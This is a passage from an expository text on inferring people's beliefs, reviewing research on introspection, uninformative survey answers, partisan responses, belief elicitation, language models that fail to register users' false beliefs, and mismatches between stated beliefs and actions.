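Other critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly could not report. These critics also reanalysed one of the supporting experiments and argued that its participants did have some access to those processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) revisits the stocking experiment and argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about.

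In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues called the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but knew of no experimental programme that continued its work. They had begun one themselves, in which they showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Many people did not notice and explained why they had "chosen" it. The researchers found very few differences in wording between these explanations and explanations of real choices. A listener may therefore be unable to recognise an invented reason from the words alone, although the finding does not prove that people also make up their reasons for real choices.

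Skilled people have a related problem, because practice makes many of their decisions automatic. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, list motor learning among the parts of the mind that are largely closed to consciousness. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten expert trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, into the main artery of the thigh. Five described the procedure with instruments and visual aids to hand. The four who described it from memory, without aids, left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps.

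The tenth surgeon had a structured interview called a cognitive task analysis, in which the interviewer goes through the procedure and asks what the expert has to decide at each point and what signs they look for. This interview produced a fuller and more accurate description than the others had. The method is a promising remedy, but because only one surgeon was interviewed this way, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the method rather than the surgeon.

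When surgeons leave a decision out of their description of a procedure, they also leave out their beliefs about what a sign means and what will happen if they act on it. A listener therefore can't conclude that an expert lacks a belief just because the expert doesn't mention it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a surgeon believes a sign is dangerous, and surgeons leave out 70% of such beliefs when they describe a procedure. If the surgeon doesn't mention the sign, the probability falls only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 1), or 41%. An observer who assumed that experts mention everything relevant would put it at zero.

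### Answers with no belief behind them

Someone who says there is a "50% chance" of rain may think that rain and dry weather are equally likely, or may mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. The answer is common in large American surveys. In *What can we learn from the fifties?*, Gouret (2015) reports that 21% of people gave it in 2008 when asked about the chance that shares would be worth more in a year, and 25% gave it in 1998 when asked about their chance of living to 75.

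Researchers who take all these answers at face value will attribute beliefs to people who have none, but deleting them all would also discard the views of people who really think the chances are even. Gouret found a way to identify some of the uninformative answers by checking them against the same person's other answers.

He used three rounds of the Survey of Economic Expectations, from July 1999 to March 2001. Interviewers asked Americans to imagine investing $1,000 in a stock fund and to give the lowest and highest amounts the investment could possibly be worth a year later. They then asked for the percent chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts, chosen from a short list by a simple rule. For example, if someone said $600 and $1,100, the interviewer would first ask about $500. Having said that the investment could not fall below $600, this person should put the chance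 that it will exceed $500 close to 100%. If they say 50%, the two answers cannot reflect the same belief.

People may use "lowest possible" loosely, so Gouret allows up to a 10% chance that the investment ends up at or below that figure. A consistent person in this example would then answer between 90% and 100%, so an answer of 50% is at least 40 percentage points too low. He treats a gap that large as a sign that the answer contains no information.

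Gouret concludes that at least 65% of the 50s were uninformative. In the larger of his two samples (1,231 people), the share was 70% in the first round, 67% in the second and 55% in the third. These figures are minimums, because the test cannot classify an answer when the first amount the interviewer asks about lies inside the person's own range, as it did for more than a quarter of the sample. The test could still misjudge someone who used "lowest" to mean a disappointing but quite likely result. But asking people directly gave a similar figure. In 2008, the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, asked people who had answered 50% about the stock market whether they thought a rise and a fall were equally likely or were just unsure. Of 3,399 people, 2,124 (62%) said they were unsure.

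A listener who misses this will get an estimate that is biased as well as noisy. Someone who calls an amount the lowest possible and then gives a 50% chance of beating it will look like a pessimist. When Gouret fitted a curve to each person's answers, most people with uninformative answers appeared to expect a loss, while most of the others appeared to expect a gain.

The error also hid a link between the risk people saw in shares and the returns they expected. Among the people in the first round whose answers were consistent enough to be broadly informative, those who saw more risk expected higher returns, and perceived risk accounted for 82% of the variation in expected returns. When Gouret included everyone he could classify, the figure was 11%. Leaving out only the uninformative 50s raised it to 43%, and leaving out all the uninformative answers raised it above 60%. The 50s were only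 60% to 65% of the uninformative answers in the larger sample. Most of the rest were other round numbers, such as 20% or 85%, which researchers usually assume are accurate to within a few points.

The follow-up question about being unsure is therefore a good remedy, but asking it only after an answer of 50 will miss many people who are guessing. Gouret also suggests starting with an amount outside the person's stated range, as a check. For events that either happen or do not, he supports Manski's suggestion of asking for a range of probabilities. Someone who says the chance that the noodle shop is open is "between 10% and 90%" shows that they hardly know.

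When a follow-up is impossible, a listener can at least give the answer less weight. Suppose a listener's best guess is that a man puts the chance of a rise in share prices at 70%, and he then says 50%. If there is a 65% chance that his answer is uninformative, the listener should keep the old guess with a weight of 0.65 and use the new figure with a weight of 0.35:

0.65 × 70% + 0.35 × 50% = 63%

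Even this assumes that the man already has a belief. If he has never thought about the stock market, repeated questions may lead him to form a belief instead of revealing one, and it would be more accurate to record that he has no view.

### Reasons to give a different answer

People can also know what they believe and say something else. Politics provides some of the best evidence, because supporters of different parties often disagree about facts that anyone can look up. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) note that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under President Clinton, and Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that inflation rose under President Reagan. They may believe these things, or they may be using the question to praise their own party or criticise the other.

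Bullock and colleagues offered some participants small payments for correct answers, which reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 60%. In one experiment, they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", and the gap fell by about 80%.

An example with invented numbers shows how an answer can depend on both the payment for being correct and the satisfaction of giving a partisan response. A woman thinks there is a 70% chance that unemployment rose under a president she supports, but she gets satisfaction worth 20 cents from saying that it fell. Without payment, she says it fell. If a correct answer earns $1, saying "rose" is worth 70 cents to her and saying "fell" is worth 30 + 20 = 50 cents, so she gives the answer she thinks is more likely. But if she thought the chance was only 55%, "rose" would be worth 55 cents and "fell" 65 cents, so she would still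 say it fell despite believing that it more likely rose.

Now suppose the question has five possible answers and a man has no idea which is right. A guess earns 20 cents on average, so without a payment for "don't know" he may as well pick the answer that favors his party. If "don't know" pays 30 cents, he will choose it unless supporting his party is worth more than 10 cents to him. Part of the gap between the parties may therefore come from people who have no belief about the answer, like many of those who answer 50% in Gouret's surveys. If the gap closes because these people choose "don't know", that does not show that the parties agree about the facts.

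*You Cannot Be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reached a similar result with nationally representative samples. When people were given a reason to be accurate, supporters of different parties differed less in their reports of economic conditions. Prior and colleagues interpret ordinary survey answers as a mixture of what partisans know and what they would like to be true.

Researchers disagree about what paid answers reveal. Bullock and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent gap between the parties' beliefs may be illusory. But payment may make people think harder than usual, in which case the paid answer is not the belief they had before. It may also lead them to give the answer they expect researchers to count as correct, even if they don't believe it. For example, someone who distrusts official unemployment figures could repeat them to earn the payment.

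Evidence also suggests that insincere answers are rare on some subjects. *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (Berinsky, 2018) reports several experiments designed to discourage people from endorsing political rumours just to express hostility. The rumours included one aimed at Republicans, that Barack Obama was a Muslim, and one aimed at Democrats, that people in the federal government knew about the September 11 attacks in advance. The treatments made almost no difference, and Berinsky concluded that most people who endorsed the rumours believed them.

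These results may be compatible. A voter may never have thought about the unemployment rate, so a dollar is enough to change the answer, but the same voter may have discussed a rumour about a president for years. A listener should be cautious about unpaid answers that flatter the speaker's party, but should not assume that every such answer is insincere. Payments also work only where someone can check the truth, which excludes many of the beliefs an assistant would need to know.

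### Questions and payments that distort answers

A payment meant to encourage honesty can distort an answer. In the earlier example of a proper scoring rule, a man who disliked risk reported a 50% chance of rain to guarantee himself $75, although he thought the chance was 70%. Economists designed the binarised scoring rule to solve this problem. It pays in chances to win a fixed prize instead of in cash, so even someone who dislikes risk should report whatever gives the best overall chance of winning.

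*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people respond to the rule as the theory predicts. The researchers told participants the exact probability of an event and then asked them to report it, so they knew what an honest answer would be. Participants who received detailed information about the payments made more false reports than those who received less, and the false reports tended to be closer to 50% than the true probability. In a separate test that did not involve beliefs, people simply chose among the payments, and most did not choose the option that is best according to the theory.

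Converting the rain example into chances of winning suggests why the middle of the scale is attractive. If the man believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports 70%, he has a 91% chance of winning the prize if it rains and a 51% chance if it does not. If he reports 60%, the figures are 84% and 64%. He loses 7 percentage points if it rains and gains 13 if it does not, but because rain is more likely, his overall chance of winning falls from 79% to 78%. That one-point loss is easier to overlook than the 13-point gain in the worse outcome.

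This error produces answers that look like uncertainty, so a researcher could conclude that people are unsure about an event when they know its probability exactly. The experiment suggests that researchers could remedy this by telling people that honesty gives them the best chance of winning, and showing them the detailed numbers only if they ask. This requires people to trust the researcher.

A survey question can go wrong even without payment. The monthly Michigan Index of Consumer Sentiment, which dates from the late 1940s, relies partly on a question about whether the country will have good or bad times financially during the next 12 months. Manski asks how people interpret a phrase like "good times financially", and what they say if they do not know what will happen.

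A leading question can change the belief it is meant to measure. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then questioned most of them about it, using a survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot that used a language model. Five of the questions implied something false about the video.

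The language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as a control condition without the misleading interview, and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled participants in 36.4% of their answers. A week later, the number of false memories it had caused was about the same. Unlike a survey, which can mislead only through its questions, a chatbot can also agree with a mistaken answer, which may make the person more confident.

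The researchers planted the misleading questions, so these figures do not measure how often an ordinary AI interviewer would mislead someone. They do show that a system can create a belief and then obtain a sincere report of it. Interviewers can reduce this danger by asking open questions and not commenting on whether an answer is right. Researchers can also ask some people only the final question and compare their answers with those from the full interview, much as Li and colleagues did for GATE.

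### When the listener does not accept the answer

Even an honest answer to a good question is useless if the listener fails to record it. Language models have a specific weakness of this kind, which Suzgun and colleagues measured with the prompt "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" Their benchmark, KaBLE, turns 1,000 statements, half true and half false, into questions about whether the statement is true, whether the user believes it, or whether a third person, such as James or Mary, believes it.

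In the journal version of their results, GPT-4o confirmed that the user held a stated belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true, but only 64.4% of the time when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Nature Asia reports that the newer models correctly classified about 91% of both true and false statements when asked only to check them, so a lack of factual knowledge does not explain the drop.

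The models also did much better when the belief was someone else's. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that the newer models were 95% accurate on a third person's false beliefs and 62.6% accurate on the user's. They can therefore represent someone's false belief, but often don't when that person is the user. One possible reason is that developers train models to correct users' mistakes, while nobody expects a model to correct a third person who isn't in the conversation.

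James Zou, one of the researchers, gives a more natural example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The model responds that the 10% figure is a myth, which is accurate but doesn't answer his question about his own belief.

This error mainly affects false beliefs, which is its worst feature for belief inference because those are the beliefs a helpful system most needs to notice. Suppose a student expresses 100 beliefs, 50 of them false, to a tutor based on GPT-4o that records them at the rates above. The tutor would record about 49 true beliefs and 32 false ones, so someone reading its notes would think that about 40% of the student's beliefs were false, rather than 50%.

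The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since released many better ones. When Nguyen and Salim repeated the test, the results depended heavily on the model. When users said "I believe" about something false, Gemma 3 27B accepted that the user held the belief 97% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B 93% of the time. The rate was only 33% for the more recent Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, but 85% for Qwen 3.5 27B, from the same family. A newer model is therefore not necessarily better at recognizing what users believe, and a developer would have to test the particular model it planned to use.

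The user's stated confidence also affects accuracy. The five largest models recorded statements such as "I am 80% confident that X" fairly well whether or not X was true. When the user was "100% confident", the models' accuracy fell by 18 to 48 percentage points on false claims but hardly changed on true ones. This is a problem for someone like Alice, whose mistake about penicillin is dangerous because she is so sure of it.

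Nguyen and Salim also examined why the models fail. On false claims, the models answered correctly in 25% of the sampled cases where their written reasoning mainly checked the fact, and in 76% of the others. This difference alone does not show that fact-checking causes wrong answers, since some prompts might encourage both. But telling the models to check facts lowered their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 37%, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions, whereas telling them not to had raised it.

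They then intervened inside the models, reducing each model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, and the model remained almost as good at judging whether the claims were true. The other nine models improved little or not at all, so for now the written instruction is the better remedy.

The test question is strange because few people ask whether they believe what they have just said, and a model could reasonably suspect that they want to know whether it is true. But a listener can both record a belief and correct it. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a management scholar quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* (2025), recommends that a system register what the speaker believes and then, if appropriate, check the fact.

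A system could record the user's stated belief in one step and assess the claim in another. Simply instructing it not to fact-check would be riskier, since Nguyen and Salim warn that this instruction could suppress corrections that users need. They also tested the instruction only in single exchanges, so it may not keep working in a long conversation. An assistant working with Alice would have to record that she thinks Charlie can take penicillin, and also tell her that he is allergic to it.

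## When words and actions imply different beliefs

Suppose Alice tells Bob that Charlie is allergic to penicillin, and then prescribes it to Charlie. She has no reason to lie and Bob has heard her correctly, but her words and her prescription imply opposite beliefs. Such conflicts are common in experiments that record what people say they believe and what they choose, even when the experimenters pay for accurate answers and good choices.

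### Predicting one thing and playing another

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had participants play 14 two-person games. In each game, both players choose one of three actions without knowing the other's choice, and the two choices together determine what each player earns. Participants also stated which actions they expected their opponents to take. An experimenter can then check whether each player chose the best response to their stated belief, which is the action with the highest expected payoff if that belief is right.

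A game from a similar experiment, in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* (Rey-Biel, 2005), shows how a mismatch can arise. Each cell lists earnings in pounds, first for the player choosing a row and then for the opponent.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 4, 8 |
| Middle | 2, 10 | 11, 1 | 3, 9 |
| Down | 1, 11 | 10, 2 | 3, 9 |

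Suppose a woman chooses a row without thinking about her opponent's payoffs. If all three columns are equally likely, Middle earns her £5.33 on average and the other rows £4.67, so she chooses Middle. The experimenter then asks her what ten opponents would do. She now looks at their payoffs and notices that Centre is usually bad for them, while Left pays them most on average. She predicts that seven will choose Left, one Centre and two Right. If she is right, Up earns her £4.80 on average, Middle £3.10 and Down £2.30, so she should have chosen Up.

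An observer who saw only her choice of Middle would get her belief wrong. Middle would be her best choice only if she expected Centre much more often than she said. If she still thought Left and Right were in the ratio of seven to two, she would have to expect Centre at least 30% of the time.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that, on average, participants failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, a later survey of such experiments by Wolff and Folli, gives a best-response rate of 52% for the earlier study, or 59% when participants stated their beliefs before acting. Random choice would give a rate of 33%.

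Carelessness would produce some mismatches even if each participant had only one belief about the opponent. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker therefore fitted one statistical model to both the actions and the stated beliefs, allowing for random errors in people's decisions, and tested whether the two were consistent. They rejected consistency, so random errors alone do not explain the mismatches.

The stated beliefs also showed deeper strategic thinking than the actions. Roughly, as Wolff and Folli describe it, participants acted as if their opponents would choose at random, but made predictions as if their opponents would respond sensibly to someone choosing at random. The woman in the example does the same. The working-paper version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* suggests that people paid more attention to the opponent's incentives when they stated beliefs than when they played.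 Polonio and Coricelli (2019), in *Testing the level of consistency between choices and beliefs in games*, tracked participants' eye movements and reached the same conclusion about many of them.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that asking participants what they expected an opponent to do had mostly insignificant effects on their later actions. If the question had simply given participants a better belief than they had before, those who answered it first should have gone on to act on that belief. Participants could apparently work out what an opponent was likely to do and then choose their own action without using that prediction.

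### Why some experiments find closer agreement

Rey-Biel found a best-response rate of 73% in ten games played by 80 students at University College London, none of whom he expected to know any game theory. He had made three main changes. The two players' earnings always added up to £12, so they could not both gain by cooperating. Payoffs were small numbers of pounds, which made the arithmetic easier. And he asked how many of ten opponents would choose each action, instead of asking for the probability that one opponent would. He thought any of these changes might explain the higher rate.

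The published version, *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009), reports a rate of 67.2%. Wolff and Folli's survey breaks this down into 69% for games with a fixed total and 65% for games without one, so the fixed total probably made little difference. The other two changes don't guarantee agreement either. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) also used payoffs of £10 or less and asked about ten opponents, but only 54% of participants' choices were best responses.

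The choice of games may matter more. In eight of the ten games in Rey-Biel's earlier paper, players could solve the game by repeatedly crossing out actions that were always worse than another. The best-response rate was between 71% and 84% in those games, but only 47.5% and 55% in the other two. In one of the eight, the row player has an action that pays more than any other whatever the opponent does. That action is the best response to every possible belief, so choosing it cannot conflict with any belief the player states. A high best-response rate in a game like this is therefore weak evidence that people act on the beliefs they state.

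### How much do other preferences explain?

An experimenter who calls a choice a mistake is assuming something about what the player wants. If the woman who chose Middle cares how much her opponent earns, her action may fit her stated belief after all. Polonio and Coricelli concluded that some of their participants were trying to find a cooperative solution.

Alempaki and colleagues tested this by asking 100 participants to rank every pair of payoffs in a game, then state their beliefs, then choose an action. When the researchers used each person's own ranking instead of money, the share of best responses rose from 54% to 57%. Among the 44 people who disliked unequal payoffs, it rose from 54% to 61%. Adjusting for risk aversion in standard ways left the average at 54%, although participants tended to avoid an action that could lead to the worst payoff in the game. Wanting something other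 than money therefore explains a small part of the mismatch in these games.

Participants were less likely to depart from the best response when doing so would reduce their payoff more. *S Equilibrium* (2023) reports a similar pattern over thirteen games, in which 63.8% of choices were the best response to the stated belief, 25.6% the second best and 10.6% the third best. If people who missed the best response had picked between the other two at random, each of the last two figures would have been about 18%. Stated beliefs and actions are therefore informative about each other, even when they do not match exactly.

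### When people are unsure what they believe

Another explanation, from Wolff and Folli, is that people may not have a single probability in mind. In their example, someone asked about a coin toss will say 50% every time, but someone asked about a football match may say 60%, then remember an injured player and say 33%, without having learned anything new. The answers about the match might also average 50%, but no single answer is a reliable estimate of that average.

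In the belief sampling model, a person has a range of possible probabilities, some more likely to come to mind than others. Each time the person needs a belief, they draw one probability from the range and treat it as correct. They act on one draw and answer the experimenter's question with another.

Suppose the woman in the noodle shop example usually thinks the shop is likely enough to be open to justify the long road, but one time in five she remembers something that makes her doubt it. Call that one-in-five chance ε. Her choice and her answer will agree if both come from her usual view or both come from the doubtful one, which has a probability of

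(1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

She will therefore seem to contradict herself 32% of the time, though her underlying range of beliefs never changes and she makes no other mistakes. If she were sure of her usual view, ε would be zero and her words and actions would always agree.

Wolff and Folli first tried to change people's uncertainty by giving them information. In each of 24 rounds, 55 participants saw between 0 and 360 choices that players in an earlier experiment had made among four boxes. They then chose a box themselves and could win €7 if a randomly selected earlier player had chosen a different one. Their best response was to pick the box they thought that player was least likely to have chosen. After choosing, they stated how likely the player was to have chosen each box.

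When participants' stated beliefs implied that one box was best, they chose it 68% of the time. To the researchers' surprise, having more information made no difference overall. The belief-sampling model suggests why. Information that supports what someone already thinks makes them more certain, but information that contradicts it can make them less certain, at least until there is enough to change their mind. Wolff and Folli found that, with more information, best responses became more common in rounds where the stated belief agreed with the information and less common in rounds where it did not. This fits the model, but it is not an independent test because the researchers adopted the model after seeing the overall result.

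Their next experiment was a better test because they made the predictions in advance. They asked 58 new participants for their beliefs twice in each of six rounds, seven seconds apart and with no new information in between. Forty-three of them changed their minds in at least two rounds about which box was least likely, and 30 did so in at least three. People whose action had matched their first answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to name the same box again. The model predicts this because agreement between an action and an answer suggests that the person is fairly certain.

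In a third experiment, participants rated how certain they were of their stated beliefs. When people were more certain than usual, they were more likely to act on what they said, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of certainty. The effect is modest, and the main analysis leaves out 30 of the 109 people who finished because, in at least half of the rounds, they chose the box they said was most likely, which was the worst possible choice. *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward, 2020) also supports the idea that beliefs vary. The large majority of its participants gave varying answers when asked repeatedly about the same game without feedback, and Friedman and Ward argue that neither learning nor measurement error can explain this.

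People's uncertainty about their own beliefs explains only part of the mismatch. Alempaki and colleagues kept participants' stated beliefs on the screen while they chose, so nobody had to come up with a belief a second time, but nearly half of the choices still didn't match the stated beliefs. Belief sampling also predicts that actions and answers will scatter around the same average belief, but Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that answers were consistently more strategic than actions.

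An observer can check which kind of mismatch it is by asking more than once. If the person's answers vary, the average is a better estimate than any single answer. If the person always says one thing and always does another, more questions will only make the conflict clearer.

### Inflation and investments

Laboratory games are unfamiliar, and people may act more consistently on beliefs about things they deal with every day. In *Inflation Expectations and Behavior*, Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2015) asked consumers what inflation they expected, then had them choose, for real money, between an investment whose payoff depended on future inflation and one with a fixed payoff. They varied the fixed payoff, like the fee in the umbrella example, to see how much inflation each person seemed to expect.

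The two measures were correlated, and most people acted on their stated expectations in a way that fitted economic theory. Those whose choices made no sense given what they had said tended to have less education and lower scores for numeracy and financial literacy. An observer could mistake their difficulty with the investment task for an unusual belief about inflation. Even so, the study is encouraging for learning beliefs from both words and actions, because it concerns a belief about the real economy and the choices were simple and designed to depend on that belief.

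People's actual investments fit their beliefs less closely. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) surveyed wealthy clients of the investment company Vanguard and compared their answers with their accounts. Investors who expected shares to return one percentage point more held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares.

A standard textbook rule shows how small this is. It sets the proportion of a portfolio in shares at

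expected return above the safe rate / (risk aversion × variance of returns)

With a risk aversion of 4 and annual returns that have a standard deviation of 20% (a variance of 0.04), each extra percentage point of expected return should add 1 / 0.16, or 6.25 percentage points, to the share of the portfolio in stocks. If one investor expects returns 5 points higher than another does, then under this rule she should hold about 31 percentage points more in stocks. At the rate Giglio and colleagues found, she would hold only 3.5 points more. An observer who used the rule to infer beliefs from the two portfolios would conclude that the investors' expectations differed by 0.56 points, about a ninth of the difference they had stated.

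Much of the gap may reflect inattention and habit. The link between beliefs and portfolios was stronger for investors who paid more attention, traded more often or were more confident in their beliefs. Changes in belief did not predict when investors would trade, but they helped predict whether those who traded bought or sold, and how much. A portfolio that nobody has touched for a year may therefore be weak evidence of what its owner expects now. Survey answers also contain errors, which would make the link look weaker than it is.

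Confidence also seems to matter for people who own no shares. Wolff and Folli cite a 2017 study by Drerup, Enke and von Gaudecker, which found that beliefs predicted stock market participation only among people who were fairly certain of them. Unlike Wolff and Folli, the stock-market researchers could not vary the information people received. People may stay out of the market because they are uncertain, or be uncertain because they decided to stay out and never looked into it.

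### Which belief is the real one?

More data can show how a person's words and actions differ, but it may not settle which of them reveals what the person believes. Philosophers disagree about what it is to have a belief.

One tradition treats belief as a disposition to act. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Frank Ramsey proposed that how strongly someone believes something is roughly how far they are prepared to act on it, and that bets can measure this. The view explains why other people's beliefs matter to us. If Alice says that Charlie is allergic to penicillin but prescribes it anyway, the prescription could kill him despite what she said. The view also allows animals and infants to have beliefs, although they cannot state them.

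As with the umbrella, Alice's action reveals her belief only if we already know something about what she wants and how she plans. The view also seems to give the wrong answer about an investor who has become pessimistic but has not looked at her account. A defender can reasonably reply that her disposition includes what she would do if she looked, and that telling a friend about her pessimism is an action too. But making this reply means giving up the simple rule that actions count for more than words.

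Other philosophers think a belief is what a person sincerely judges to be true. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), Tamar Gendler considers visitors who step onto a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon. They tremble, although they are sure the glass will hold. Gendler argues that they do believe it is safe, and calls the automatic, habitual state that makes them tremble an "alief". Beliefs respond to evidence in a way that aliefs may not. An engineer's report could change a visitor's judgement about the glass without affecting the trembling.

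This works well for reflexes, and it could explain Alice's prescription if she signed it out of habit. It is harder to apply to Alempaki and colleagues' participants, who had time to think, could see their stated beliefs, and were choosing for money. If deliberate choices can also depart from what people believe, then we can predict less about what someone will do from their beliefs.

Eric Schwitzgebel argues that some people are in between believing something and not believing it. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he describes Juliet, a professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely maintains that all races are equally intelligent. But her spontaneous reactions are biased, such as being more surprised when a black student says something clever than when a white student does. For Schwitzgebel, having a belief means having a whole pattern of dispositions to say, do,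 feel and infer things. Juliet has only part of the pattern, so it would be misleading to say simply that she believes all races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't.

If we know what Juliet will say in an argument and how she will react in a seminar, it is not obvious what else we would learn by being told what she "really" believes. This is one reply to the objection that describing only what she will say and do avoids the question.

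### What a system should record

A system that accepted the first view would record that Alice believes Charlie can take penicillin. This may be the most useful estimate for predicting her next prescription. *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008) found that beliefs inferred with a model could predict players' actions in a repeated game better than the players' stated beliefs. It also found that asking people for their beliefs could change how they played, which is another reason for caution when predicting what someone will do when nobody has asked what they believe.

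If sincere judgement is what counts, the system should record that Alice believes Charlie is allergic and treat the prescription as a slip. This is the better estimate for a system that acts on her behalf. In the earlier game, one woman predicted that seven opponents in ten would choose Left. An assistant playing for her should choose Up, which is worth £4.80 according to her forecast. If it inferred her belief from her past choice and played Middle, it would repeat a choice that her forecast gives a reason to reject. Her forecast could be wrong about the opponents and still be what she believes.

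On Schwitzgebel's view, either record alone would leave something out. The system should keep both and note when each applies, such as "says the patient is allergic when asked, but prescribes penicillin when in a hurry". If the software can store only one number, the designer has to choose it based on how the system will use it.

Averaging Alice's words and actions would be a mistake, although averaging makes sense when someone's answers vary at random. A system that recorded her as believing there is a 50% chance of an allergy would predict neither what she says nor what she does. It might also show her evidence that Charlie is allergic, which she already accepts, when she needs someone to point out what she has just prescribed.

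## Experiments that compare telling with showing

Bob had both Alice's words and her prescription as evidence. A system often has only one of the two, or has time to collect only one, so its designer needs to know whether to ask people or watch them. Researchers have compared the two methods in several experiments, but few measured belief. In some, a learner had to learn a concept that a teacher already knew. In others, an AI agent had to predict a person's preferences.

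The teaching experiments come closer to belief inference. A teacher who knows that pink shapes earn points believes that they do, and a learner who ends up with the same rule has worked out what the teacher believes. So the results about how much telling and showing can each convey, and about what two people need to have in common, should hold for beliefs. But the human teachers had correct information and wanted the learner to understand, and the learner knew what the teachers were trying to achieve. An observer of someone like Alice can't count on any of this.

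The preference experiments show how well people can describe what guides their choices. Tastes may be harder to describe than many beliefs, since it is easier to write "the shop is open" than to describe how much risk one likes. The gap between telling and showing could therefore be quite different for beliefs.

### Teaching a rule

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired people for an online game. The learner moved a character around a screen of shapes and had eight seconds to collect the good ones. Each shape was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. It was worth either 1 point or −1, and only the teacher could see the values. After each round, some teachers sent the learner messages, while others replayed the round as the learner watched. After ten rounds, learners reported what they thought each of the eight kinds of shape was worth.

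The first experiment had 416 participants and used rules with complexity scores of 1, 4 and 6. The score is roughly the number of features in the shortest statement of the rule. "Triangles are good" scores 1, and "solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good" scores 4.

Learners did worse on harder rules with both messages and demonstrations, but the drop was larger with demonstrations. Under the equation the researchers fitted to the answers, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with messages as with demonstrations for the simplest rules, 2.3 times as high for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times as high for the hardest.

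Demonstrations are a slow way to teach a rule because each one reveals only part of it. If each of eight kinds of shape is worth either 1 or −1, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Learning the value of one kind eliminates half of the remaining rules, so a learner who assumed nothing about the rule would need to learn all eight values. A sentence can pick out one of the 256 rules straight away. Someone who only watches has to fill the gaps with an assumption, and people tend to assume that rules are simple. If the teacher mostly collects triangles, the learner may decide that all triangles are good and nothing else is. Learners who had watched demonstrations did report simpler rules than those who had read messages, although the difference was only just statistically significant.

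The same should apply to a belief with exceptions. Suppose Alice believes that penicillin is right for ear infections unless the patient is allergic or takes a drug that interferes with it. Someone who watches her treat a dozen ordinary patients will probably conclude that she gives penicillin for ear infections. Asking her whether she has thought about the exceptions is much quicker than watching her to find out.

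### When teacher and learner see different things

A teacher can give an explanation like "solid pink shapes" only if they can see the shapes' colour and fill. In a second experiment, with 568 people, Sumers and colleagues hid the objects' colour, outline and fill from some teachers, leaving visible only where the good and bad objects were. These teachers wrote things like "top left the top 2 are negative", which helped little in the next round because the objects were in new places. Even with the simplest rules, their learners collected fewer points over the game than learners who watched demonstrations.

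Hiding the features made little difference to demonstrations. Most teachers collected as many points as they could, which did not require seeing colours. Three quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score.

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had found the same pattern in an earlier game, in which objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. The 164 pairs earned these average scores:

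| | Teacher sees colours, shapes and values | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59 points, so messages from a teacher who could not see the colours and shapes did not raise the average score. Both kinds of teaching led to scores far below the 168 points that people earned when they could see the values themselves.

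The researchers also assumed noisy rationality when they used what learners collected in the last three rounds to estimate their beliefs. They treated an object's worth to a learner as the sum of weights for its features, such as "pink", "circle" and "pink circle". Every learner wanted points, so a high weight on "circle" means that the learner thought circles were valuable, not that they liked circles.

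According to these estimates, people who watched demonstrations were more likely to learn that circles in general were good. Only people whose teachers sent messages and could see the colours gave enough weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape. But those teachers often named the best objects immediately and mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. Demonstrations therefore gave learners a broader but less precise picture than messages did.

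Both games probably make demonstrations look like better evidence of belief than they usually are. Learners knew the teacher wanted points, so when a teacher went out of their way to collect a circle, the obvious explanation was that circles were valuable. An observer who doesn't know what someone wants can't draw that conclusion, as in the example of the two women on the road to the noodle shop.

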